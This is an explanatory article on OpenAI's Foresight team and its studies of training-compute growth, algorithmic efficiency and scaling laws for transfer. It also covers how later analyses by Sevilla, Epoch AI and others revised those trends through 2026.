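# OpenAI's Foresight team and its studies of AI compute and efficiency trends

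## What was OpenAI's Foresight team, and what did it publish?

The Foresight team was a small research group at OpenAI that measured the inputs to AI progress from about 2018 to 2020. It found that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, and that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation by 2019. Both findings became common reference points for AI forecasters. The team's members also studied how neural networks behave as they grow.

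### Aims and place within OpenAI

The fullest account of the team's purpose comes from Danny Hernandez, a research scientist on the team. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described its task as understanding the science underlying machine learning and the field's large-scale trends, then passing that understanding to people making decisions. These included researchers choosing an agenda, officials, companies, and anyone wondering whether to work on AI.

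Hernandez thought such people often talked past each other. Some argued about what AI might do one day, while others regarded speculation as unscientific and would discuss only what existing systems could do. A measured trend is useful to both groups because it describes the present, and readers can also extend it and ask what would stop it. He suspected that most audiences would accept an extended trend more readily than the judgment of a panel of skilled forecasters, though he found such panels convincing himself. He also acknowledged that the measurements didn't fully capture AI progress, which he called one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure. A company can count its revenue and costs, which closely track its goals, but no measure tracks AI progress that closely.

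The team was "mostly ex-physicists", and Hernandez linked that background to how it approached research. His colleagues mainly wanted to know why things worked, while machine learning researchers generally try to get the best score on the current test.

OpenAI counted Foresight among its safety teams, though the other teams' work was more obviously about safety. Reflection, led by Paul Christiano, worked on getting AI systems to learn well from human feedback and do what people really want. Clarity worked on interpretability, the attempt to see what individual parts of a neural network are doing, and had just released a collection of visualizations called Microscope. Another group studied safe exploration, or how a learning system can try things out without causing damage. When Koehler asked how safety research related to capabilities research, Hernandez did not try to separate the two, and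 answered that better prediction makes a lab both safer and more capable.

Foresight also worked closely with OpenAI's policy staff. Their head, Jack Clark, argued that governments should track AI progress themselves, and Foresight tried to provide good examples of such tracking. It wrote its blog posts for any decision-maker, putting the main result in the first sentences and in a graph. Clark and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had both testified on AI before congressional committees, and Hernandez saw such testimony as a way to get the evidence to lawmakers.

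### Members, leadership and the move to Anthropic

Hernandez came to this work from forecasting. He started as an analyst at Twitch, the video-game streaming site, and became a data scientist there. After reading Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* and Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, he began asking colleagues to put probabilities on their plans. In a day he built a calibration exercise from the company's past numbers, in which staff guessed a figure and immediately saw the answer. With practice, the things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. He then consulted for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on calibration training and on attaching forecasts to grants, and began to think about forecasting AI. OpenAI appealed to him because it offered time with experts, which is a forecaster's scarcest resource. The post had no job description.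 He met someone at the company and talked with them more and more often, and that person became his manager.

Hernandez led some of the team's studies, but that does not show that he headed the team. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that he led that research, and Koehler introduced him simply as a research scientist. The best candidate for head is Sam McCandlish, a theoretical physicist. According to The Org's directory profile, *Sam McCandlish*, he was a research lead in AI safety at OpenAI and "built a team to study the science and scaling of ML". That closely matches Hernandez's description of Foresight, but the profile does not name the team, so identifying it as Foresight is an inference. Dario Amodei, who wrote the 2018 compute study with Hernandez, was OpenAI's vice president of research and led several teams working on long-term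 safety, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*. Foresight may well have been one of those teams.

In May 2020 the team had two theoretical physicists and one experimental physicist, Tom Henighan. Henighan was the team's research engineer and had become keen to apply after hearing an 80,000 Hours podcast. Hernandez did not name the theorists, who were probably McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan, a Johns Hopkins physicist, wrote his doctoral thesis on holography, according to Wikiwand's *Jared Kaplan*.

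The team was still recruiting that month. OpenAI ended its blog post on the efficiency study by inviting readers to apply to the Foresight or Policy team. The team had probably broken up by the following February, when Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) released *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Its title page has the note "Work performed at OpenAI" for Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, which usually means that an author has since left. All three went to Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. McCandlish was a co-founder, and Henighan describes himself as one of the first employees. Amodei became chief executive. Hernandez also joined, and by the time he appeared on Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), he had moved on to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The bibliography dblp lists a 2022 paper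 on repeated training data by Hernandez, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, Hernandez's co-author on the efficiency study.

OpenAI continued to study the subject under another name. Its 2025 job advertisement *RE/RS, Scaling Laws (Foundations)* described a Scaling Laws group inside the company's Architecture organisation and listed capability improvements as one direct product of the work.

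### Units, terms and the three inputs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. The 2018 study's unit, the petaflop/s-day, multiplies speed by time to give a number of operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. A chip that sustained 10^14 operations per second would take ten days to perform that many. "Compute" means the total number of operations, here usually the number used to train one model.

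Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model. OpenAI pointed out that a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use, so inference accounts for most of a successful product's lifetime cost. Hernandez and Brown still counted training compute, because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about what those systems cost to run.

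The studies report growth as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so small differences between short doubling times make a large difference to annual growth. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, 16 months means about 1.7 times, and two years means about 1.4 times.

The two-year figure is Moore's law. Gordon Moore's original 1965 observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but in the Foresight studies Moore's law means that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is about 11-fold growth over seven years. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that ordinary processors kept to this pace very reliably from 1960 until around 2000 and then improved more slowly.

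All these measurements are based on dividing AI progress into three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute was the easy one to measure. Hernandez said that once he and Amodei had measured it, the uncertainty lay in the other two, so he looked for the best way to measure them. The efficiency study was his attempt to measure progress in algorithms. For data, he had only a general idea in 2020, which was to track sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to learn something. Game-playing programs were practising for thousands of human lifetimes, but only ten or a hundred examples exist in the world for some valuable tasks.

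### Two papers on how training behaves

Before turning to data, the team published two studies of training. In *How AI Training Scales* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei introduced the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much the corrections that a network computes from different training examples differ. When they differ a lot, averaging over more examples at once helps, so the measure predicts how many processors can usefully work in parallel on a training run. Harder tasks allowed far more processors. Hernandez loosely estimated that playing the video game Dota 2 allowed at least a thousand times as many as recognizing handwritten digits. This matters for the growth of compute because extra money buys a larger training run only if many machines can share the work.

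*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, described how text-predicting models improve with size, data and compute. Their error followed a power law over several orders of magnitude, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by the same proportion. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well a large model would predict text before training it.

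Some details of the 2020 scaling laws were wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested at larger scale with better training settings and found the laws suboptimal. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that for several years developers had built models too big for the amount of training data they used, and that training for longer gave perhaps a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency.

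### Scaling Laws for Transfer

The 2021 paper studied the third input, data. People learn a new skill quickly because they draw on what they already know. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to measure how much a neural network benefits from prior learning in the same way, expressed as an amount of data. Hernandez led the project and ran most of the experiments, while McCandlish oversaw it and prepared the dataset.

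The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict Python code. Some models were trained only on Python. Others were trained first on 24 billion characters of ordinary text from web pages, Wikipedia and books (pretraining), and then on Python (fine-tuning). A third set was pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model size and the amount of Python each varied over four orders of magnitude. The researchers tested every model on Python code that was not in its training data.

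Their central quantity is the effective data transferred, T, which is the amount of Python that pretraining saves. If a pretrained model is fine-tuned on F characters of Python, a model of the same size trained from scratch would need F + T characters to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, T was about a thousand times F.

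Across the experiments with scarce data, one formula fitted well:

T = k × F^α × N^β

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula puts T at about 140 million characters, some 470 times F. The graph shows a ratio of about a thousand, so the fit can be off by a factor of two at a single point. Making the model ten times larger multiplies T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, to roughly 340 million characters. Getting the same increase by collecting more Python would take about 130 times as much of it, since 130^0.18 is also about 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues, treating β as twice α, rounded this to 100, so a tenfold larger model increases transfer about as much as a hundredfold more fine-tuning data. The ratio is large because additional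 fine-tuning data does so little for transfer; the larger model increases the transferred data only 2.4-fold.

The benefit of pretraining also shrinks as real data accumulates. The multiplier T/F falls by a factor of more than six for each tenfold increase in F. When the Python dataset was small and fixed, models trained from scratch reached a point where extra parameters brought no improvement. Pretrained models kept improving as they grew, though more slowly than they would have with plentiful data.

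Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data left β at 0.38, raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. The researchers inferred that β depends on the network design and the target task, while α measures how close the pretraining data is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. Two mixtures are thin evidence for this. They also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was about a hundred times larger than their own. At that size, pretraining on text alone would be worth about 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on text and code about 4.1 billion. That is about ten times as much, but they had expected code to help more.

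The ordinary text may already have contained some Python, so part of the "transfer" could have been direct training on Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether Python already in the text explained this, the team mixed in a further 0.3% of real Python. If that Python explained the whole effect, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from the non-Python text.

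With abundant data, the result reversed for small models. Models with about a million parameters did worse after pretraining than when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python, and more data did not close the gap. The team called this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the weights in a state from which they adapt poorly. The team did not investigate whether better tuning would have prevented it or whether larger models would behave differently. The formula covers only the low-data regime, where a model has at most a tenth of the data it would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. The team also took its training settings from work on ordinary text, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished warming up.

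The largest limitation was that every measurement ended in Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, widened the range with five targets: mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, company emails, invented biographies and the genome of a house cat. He used a different formula, which Mikami and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for images:

loss = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

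In this version, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. G, the "transfer gap", is what fine-tuning must still overcome even after unlimited pretraining. It ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for the invented biographies, so the extent to which pretraining can replace task data depends heavily on the task. G is an imperfect measure of a task's distance from the pretraining data. The cat genome had a G of only 0.55 despite being nothing like English, which Barnett attributed to the sequence having little learnable structure.

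Barnett fine-tuned only one size of model, with 2.8 billion parameters, on very small datasets, so his results cannot confirm or correct the exponent of 0.38. Mikami and colleagues also found that larger models transfer better, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that enlarging a bilingual language model helped more than enlarging its pretraining data. However, the exponents of 0.18 and 0.38 describe only one case, transfer from text to Python. Barnett suggested that the transfer gap may shrink as models grow, which would help to explain why pretraining works so well in the largest models, but he did not test this.

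## How fast did training compute grow, and did the trend last?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A later, larger dataset gives nearly the same rate for those years. But the record for training compute then barely rose for about three years. Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has doubled roughly every five months.

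### Choosing the models and estimating their compute

Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model because they thought it was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The speed of one chip doesn't reflect the growing number of chips used in each run. The size of the biggest data centre doesn't reflect how much compute could go into one model, because there were limits on how many chips could usefully work on it.

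The study included systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Its chart shows fifteen, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017. The study counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, whatever the numerical precision.

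Where a paper described its network fully, the researchers counted the operations:

compute = add-multiplies per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × epochs

A forward pass runs one example through the network. The 2 is there because an add-multiply is two operations. The 3 covers the forward pass plus the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the network and costs about twice as much. An epoch is one trip through the whole training set. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image and saw 1.2 million images 90 times. OpenAI put the total at 4.7 × 10^17 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs multiply to slightly more, 4.9 × 10^17.)

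Where the description was incomplete, they worked from the hardware:

compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

AlexNet's creators reported training it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. Two cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × one third gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The one third is the assumed utilization, the share of peak speed the cards achieved. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for graphics chips and 17% for ordinary processors, based on their own experience.

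Most of the estimates came from counting operations, and a sizeable minority from chip time. The appendix works five systems both ways:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

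The largest disagreement is a factor of 1.4, so the utilization guess seems to have been good, at least for these five. (For Deep Speech 2 they assumed 50%.) In most cases they also confirmed the figure with the people who built the system.

### From 300,000-fold growth to 3.4 months

A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at 3.4 months each. That is close to the 61 months between AlexNet (September 2012) and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017). OpenAI derived the published rate from the slope of a line fitted through all fifteen points, so this calculation is only a check on it.

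OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law, which would have yielded 12-fold growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after the post, preserves that wording. The 3.5 was loosely rounded from the fitted value of 3.43 months in the chart's caption. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months and the comparison to a two-year Moore's law, which would have yielded only 7-fold growth. The 300,000-fold figure did not change.

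Better chips explain part of the increase, but Amodei and Hernandez gave more weight to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and to their employers being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Researchers then adopted methods that could make good use of many more chips, such as training on very large batches of examples or having a program play against itself and learn from the games.

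### How far the data can be trusted

OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of two to three. Errors of that size would not overturn the trend. If the AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero figures were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the growth would change ninefold, or by about three doublings out of 18, and the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

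The choice of systems matters more. A list of runs that "used a lot of compute for their time" covers the most compute-intensive projects, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. OpenAI's appendix lists important work that needed far less. The original transformer, published in 2017, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used. OpenAI also didn't apply its criterion strictly. The chart includes DQN, an early game-playing system from DeepMind that used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet. Including such a low value early in the period makes a fitted line steeper.

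One of the higher points, for Google's neural machine translation system, is partly a guess. The published training time (96 chips for nine days) gives about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But the version Google put into service was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, with one pass through it instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. Amodei and Hernandez took the geometric mean, √(10 × 100) or about 32, and plotted 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 250, but one such point among fifteen cannot change the slope much. The omission of AlphaGo Zero from the worked examples is a bigger problem, because the 300,000-fold headline depends on it.

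### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959. They added about ten older results, including the perceptron (an early single-layer network), the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the digit-recognition network LeNet-5. Where they could, they rebuilt the old models in code and counted the operations automatically. Old papers often omitted details of the machines, so they aimed only to get the order of magnitude right.

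From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Sastry and colleagues thought early growth was probably slow because machines were limited and people were unwilling to spend much on scaling up an experiment.

They also remarked that the booms and busts in the usual history of AI don't show up in the data. "AI winters", the periods when funding dried up, seem to have had little effect on training compute. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because at a two-year doubling, compute takes almost seven years to grow tenfold, so a tenfold error could hide a pause of several years. The chart also covers only systems that learn, so it leaves out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which attracted much of the investment in that period.

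### The record stalls

*AI and Compute* said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but it seems to have stopped at about the time the post came out. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the post's data and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled since then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarises his comparison by noting that GPT-3, which used the most compute of any model in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, and if compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the record would have grown about 550-fold in that time.

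### Three eras and two explanations

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, eight times as many as the 2018 chart included. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. For models from 2020 onward, they used their own judgment because those models had had little time to gather citations. They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods. To get error ranges, they refitted the trend 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

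They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Large scale, late 2015 to 2022 (large models only) | 16 | 9.9 months |

The large-scale era overlaps with the one before it. According to this account, big companies began training a few models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, that used about a hundred times more compute than ordinary milestone models, which continued the earlier trend.

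For 2012 to 2022, the doubling time across all models was 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.7. At that rate, compute grows about 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 times at OpenAI's rate. The two studies are consistent for the years they share. When Sevilla and colleagues kept only the 31 systems between AlexNet and AlphaZero, twice as many as in OpenAI's sample, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 that includes OpenAI's 3.4.

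Sevilla and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the gap. All the models may follow a single trend that slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have mixed two groups, with a handful of very large models near the end of its chart pulling the line up. They preferred the second explanation, partly because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017, and partly because they thought the largest projects reflected a sharp break in funding. Their numbers for ordinary models fit this explanation well, with training compute doubling every 4.5 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards.

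A simple slowdown doesn't fit the figures well. Across all models, training compute doubled every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole decade, which is slower than either part. This can happen because the later trend line starts well below the point where the earlier one ends, at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP against 10^21. Excluding the large models shrinks this twentyfold drop to about fivefold, so mixing them with the other models can't fully explain it either. Perhaps the dataset includes more of the modest models from recent years because they are easier to find.

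The distinction between "large" and "regular" models is also partly a matter of judgment. The researchers picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction and listed 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time for large models only a little, from 10.3 months to 11.6. They suggested several reasons why compute growth might have slowed for the largest models, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one huge model across many machines, cost, and large models that companies had not made public.

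### Were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero off the trend?

Estimates of this growth depend heavily on two systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, that was over ten times more than any earlier model, and nothing of similar size followed until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. The two systems made growth look faster in 2018, when they were at the end of the data, but they make later growth look slower in a dataset that runs to 2022, where they fall near the start of the large-scale era.

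The case for treating them as exceptions rests partly on money. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came nearly three years later and used more compute. DeepMind seems to have been willing to spend on Go what nobody would yet spend on anything else. The fit also improves without them. Among models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022, leaving the two out raises the share of variation that the trend line explains from 66% to 93%. The doubling time changes less, from 8.5 months to 7.5. (The paper's text gives a full year for the slower case, which doesn't match its own table.)

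The argument for keeping these runs, despite their unusual size, is that OpenAI set out to measure the largest training runs, and these were the largest. Sevilla and colleagues generally advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs at all, because a few outliers can dominate the result.

Both sides are partly right, but the 3.4-month doubling does not hold up even without the two systems. When they are excluded, the training compute of record-setting models doubled about every seven months both before and after 2016, with a jump of several hundredfold in between. If that is right, OpenAI's figure combined fairly steady growth with a one-time jump in what companies were willing to spend. The figure was correct for 2012 to 2017 but a poor guide to later growth.

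### Growth up to 2026

Epoch AI, the research institute that Sevilla co-founded, still maintains the dataset, and compute growth for frontier models has sped up again. In *Trends in AI*, last updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. That means compute has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold in total. For AI models generally, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, or a doubling every 5.6 months, which almost exactly matches the three-eras result. Most of that growth came from higher spending.

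The largest run in Epoch's summary is Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Bhatia (2026) gives a newer estimate of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the figure for Grok 4 and more than 50 million times what the first GPT model needed in 2018. The estimate appears in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article.

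These numbers are less certain than the ones from 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez could usually ask the people who had trained the model. Companies now disclose little about their training runs. Epoch AI grades its estimates by quality. The best are accurate to within a factor of three, and the worst may be off by a factor of 30. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from the model's test scores. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The difference between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore within the margin of error.

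The gap between OpenAI's old trend line and actual training runs is far too large for that to matter. AlphaGo Zero's training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine years of doubling every 3.4 months is nearly 32 doublings, which would put the record run of late 2026 at about 6 × 10^32 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is below that by a factor of roughly 600,000, and Grok 4 was already below the trend by a factor of about 55,000 when it came out in July 2025. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equal about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors. At full theoretical speed, they would take about 900 years to finish the run that the old trend implies.

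The record for training compute grew about 6,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra. It doubled every eight or nine months on average, including the years when it was flat. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have given about 23-fold growth over the same period.

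## How much less compute does the same result need as algorithms improve?

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, compared with two years for Moore's law. Later estimates of the yearly reduction, mostly for language models, range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because some of the gain seems to appear only in large training runs.

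### Fixing the result and counting the cost

Gains in test scores are hard to add up into a measure of progress, because a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, and scores don't reflect the compute used to reach them. Computer scientists judge a sorting method by how many operations it needs to sort a given list. Hernandez and Brown judged neural networks in the same way, by how much compute they need to reach a given result.

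Their fixed target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right label is among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They took newer networks, mostly from open-source code with its recommended settings, trained each from scratch on the same 1.28 million images, and noted when it first matched AlexNet. The cost is then:

compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

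Every network trained on the same images, so the compute ratio between two networks depends only on their epochs and operations per image. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 gigaflops (billion operations) per image, for a product of 69.3. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, took 4 epochs at 0.39 gigaflops per image, for a product of 1.56. AlexNet therefore used about 44 times as much compute.

| Record holder | Year | Epochs | Gigaflops per image | Reduction from AlexNet |
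|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Later networks saved compute by training for fewer epochs, using less compute per epoch, or both. EfficientNet needed about 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, and each epoch took half as much compute. GoogLeNet's epochs each took 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet's, but it needed only an eleventh as many. Most of ShuffleNet's savings came from using less compute per epoch. The table lists only networks that set a new low for compute. Two of the ten networks it leaves out, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy, though VGG-11 went on to a higher final score.

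Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to five ideas: sparsity (leaving out many of the connections between units), batch normalization (rescaling the signals between layers to keep training stable), residual connections (shortcuts past some layers), automated search for network designs, and choosing the right size of network for the target. They ran few experiments that removed one feature at a time, so these attributions are informed opinion. They credit sparsity with GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to suit the easier target cut compute 2.1-fold. The inventors of batch normalization had reported a 14-fold saving on another target. Multiplying that by GoogLeNet's 4.3 gives about 60, which is more than the whole measured gain, so the savings from separate ideas evidently overlap.

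### Other tasks

The same method gave faster progress outside image recognition, though over shorter periods:

| Result matched | Newer system | Reduction in compute | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | EfficientNet-b1 | 10-fold | 4 years |
| Seq2Seq (English–French translation) | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| GNMT (English–French translation) | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
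| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5-fold | 2 months |

For translation, training Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 operations. The base transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18, and it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through, so it needed about 61 times less compute to reach the same result (4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18)). For Go, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. It matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so it needed about 8 times less compute to reach the same level.

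Hernandez and Brown warned against reading the Go and Dota figures as rates of progress for the whole field, because each came from one research group over a short time. The Dota comparison is also flawed because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so part of the first run's compute went to adapting to the changes.

### How firm is 44-fold?

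AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points over the remaining 28. If training had stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. The measurement is also sensitive to EfficientNet's training time, which was only 4 epochs. One more epoch would have lowered the gain to about 36-fold. The 4-epoch result came from an extra experiment that EfficientNet's designers ran with a shorter warm-up.

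The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the network, and the standard schedule cuts it tenfold at set points. Many networks first matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after such a cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often multiplied the measured gain by two to four. This is defensible because AlexNet's designers had tuned it for its own final accuracy, while nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach that accuracy quickly. But it means a modest change of method can shift the result by as much as several years of progress would.

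Their largest reservation is that the measurement may understate progress, because it starts with AlexNet and leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. They guessed that enlarging DQN, the early game-playing system, until it could play Go at AlphaGo's level might have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. No one would pay to run that comparison, so the saving can't be observed. The measurement also covers only the final training run, which leaves out the compute used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

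The compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy halved every 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's. This similarity is reassuring, but the comparison covers only two accuracy levels on one dataset.

### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for both increased compute and better algorithms. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. OpenAI compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation. With 2012 as the base, a 2018 system's effective compute is the amount developers would have needed to match its ability by scaling up 2012 methods, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that".

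Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They used the 25-fold gain because the compute figures stopped at 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 held the efficiency record. EfficientNet reached a 44-fold gain a year later. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical compute accounts for about four-fifths of the 7.5-million-fold increase.

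They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper. It relies heavily on the figure of 25, which comes from small image classifiers, while the 300,000 comes mostly from systems that play games and translate. They thought 25 was probably too low for those systems, because efficiency had improved faster in translation and the figure left out savings from new capabilities. They also assumed, without testing it, that a saving measured on a run of AlexNet's size holds for runs hundreds of thousands of times larger.

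### The abandoned tracker

OpenAI planned to continue the measurements. In May 2020 it announced a public list of efficiency records for image recognition and translation, and invited researchers to submit new ones. The list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), was last updated on June 1, 2020 ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). In June 2025 it still held only results from the original paper, and the folder for supporting calculations contained a placeholder. OpenAI had given Hernandez as the contact for suggestions, and his later move to Anthropic may have left the list without a maintainer.

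The list also has an unexplained error. It gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it, a 23-fold reduction, but records the reduction as 10-fold. The result for the second accuracy level is therefore less certain than the result for the first. Epoch AI has since taken over this kind of tracking and collects its work in *AI software progress*.

### Estimates from published models

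Retraining old networks is laborious, so later researchers mostly inferred the rate from published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, started from a dataset of 124 ImageNet models and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year of publication. If a later year raises accuracy as much as doubling compute does, algorithms have halved the compute needed for the same accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months, or falls about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate of 16 months.

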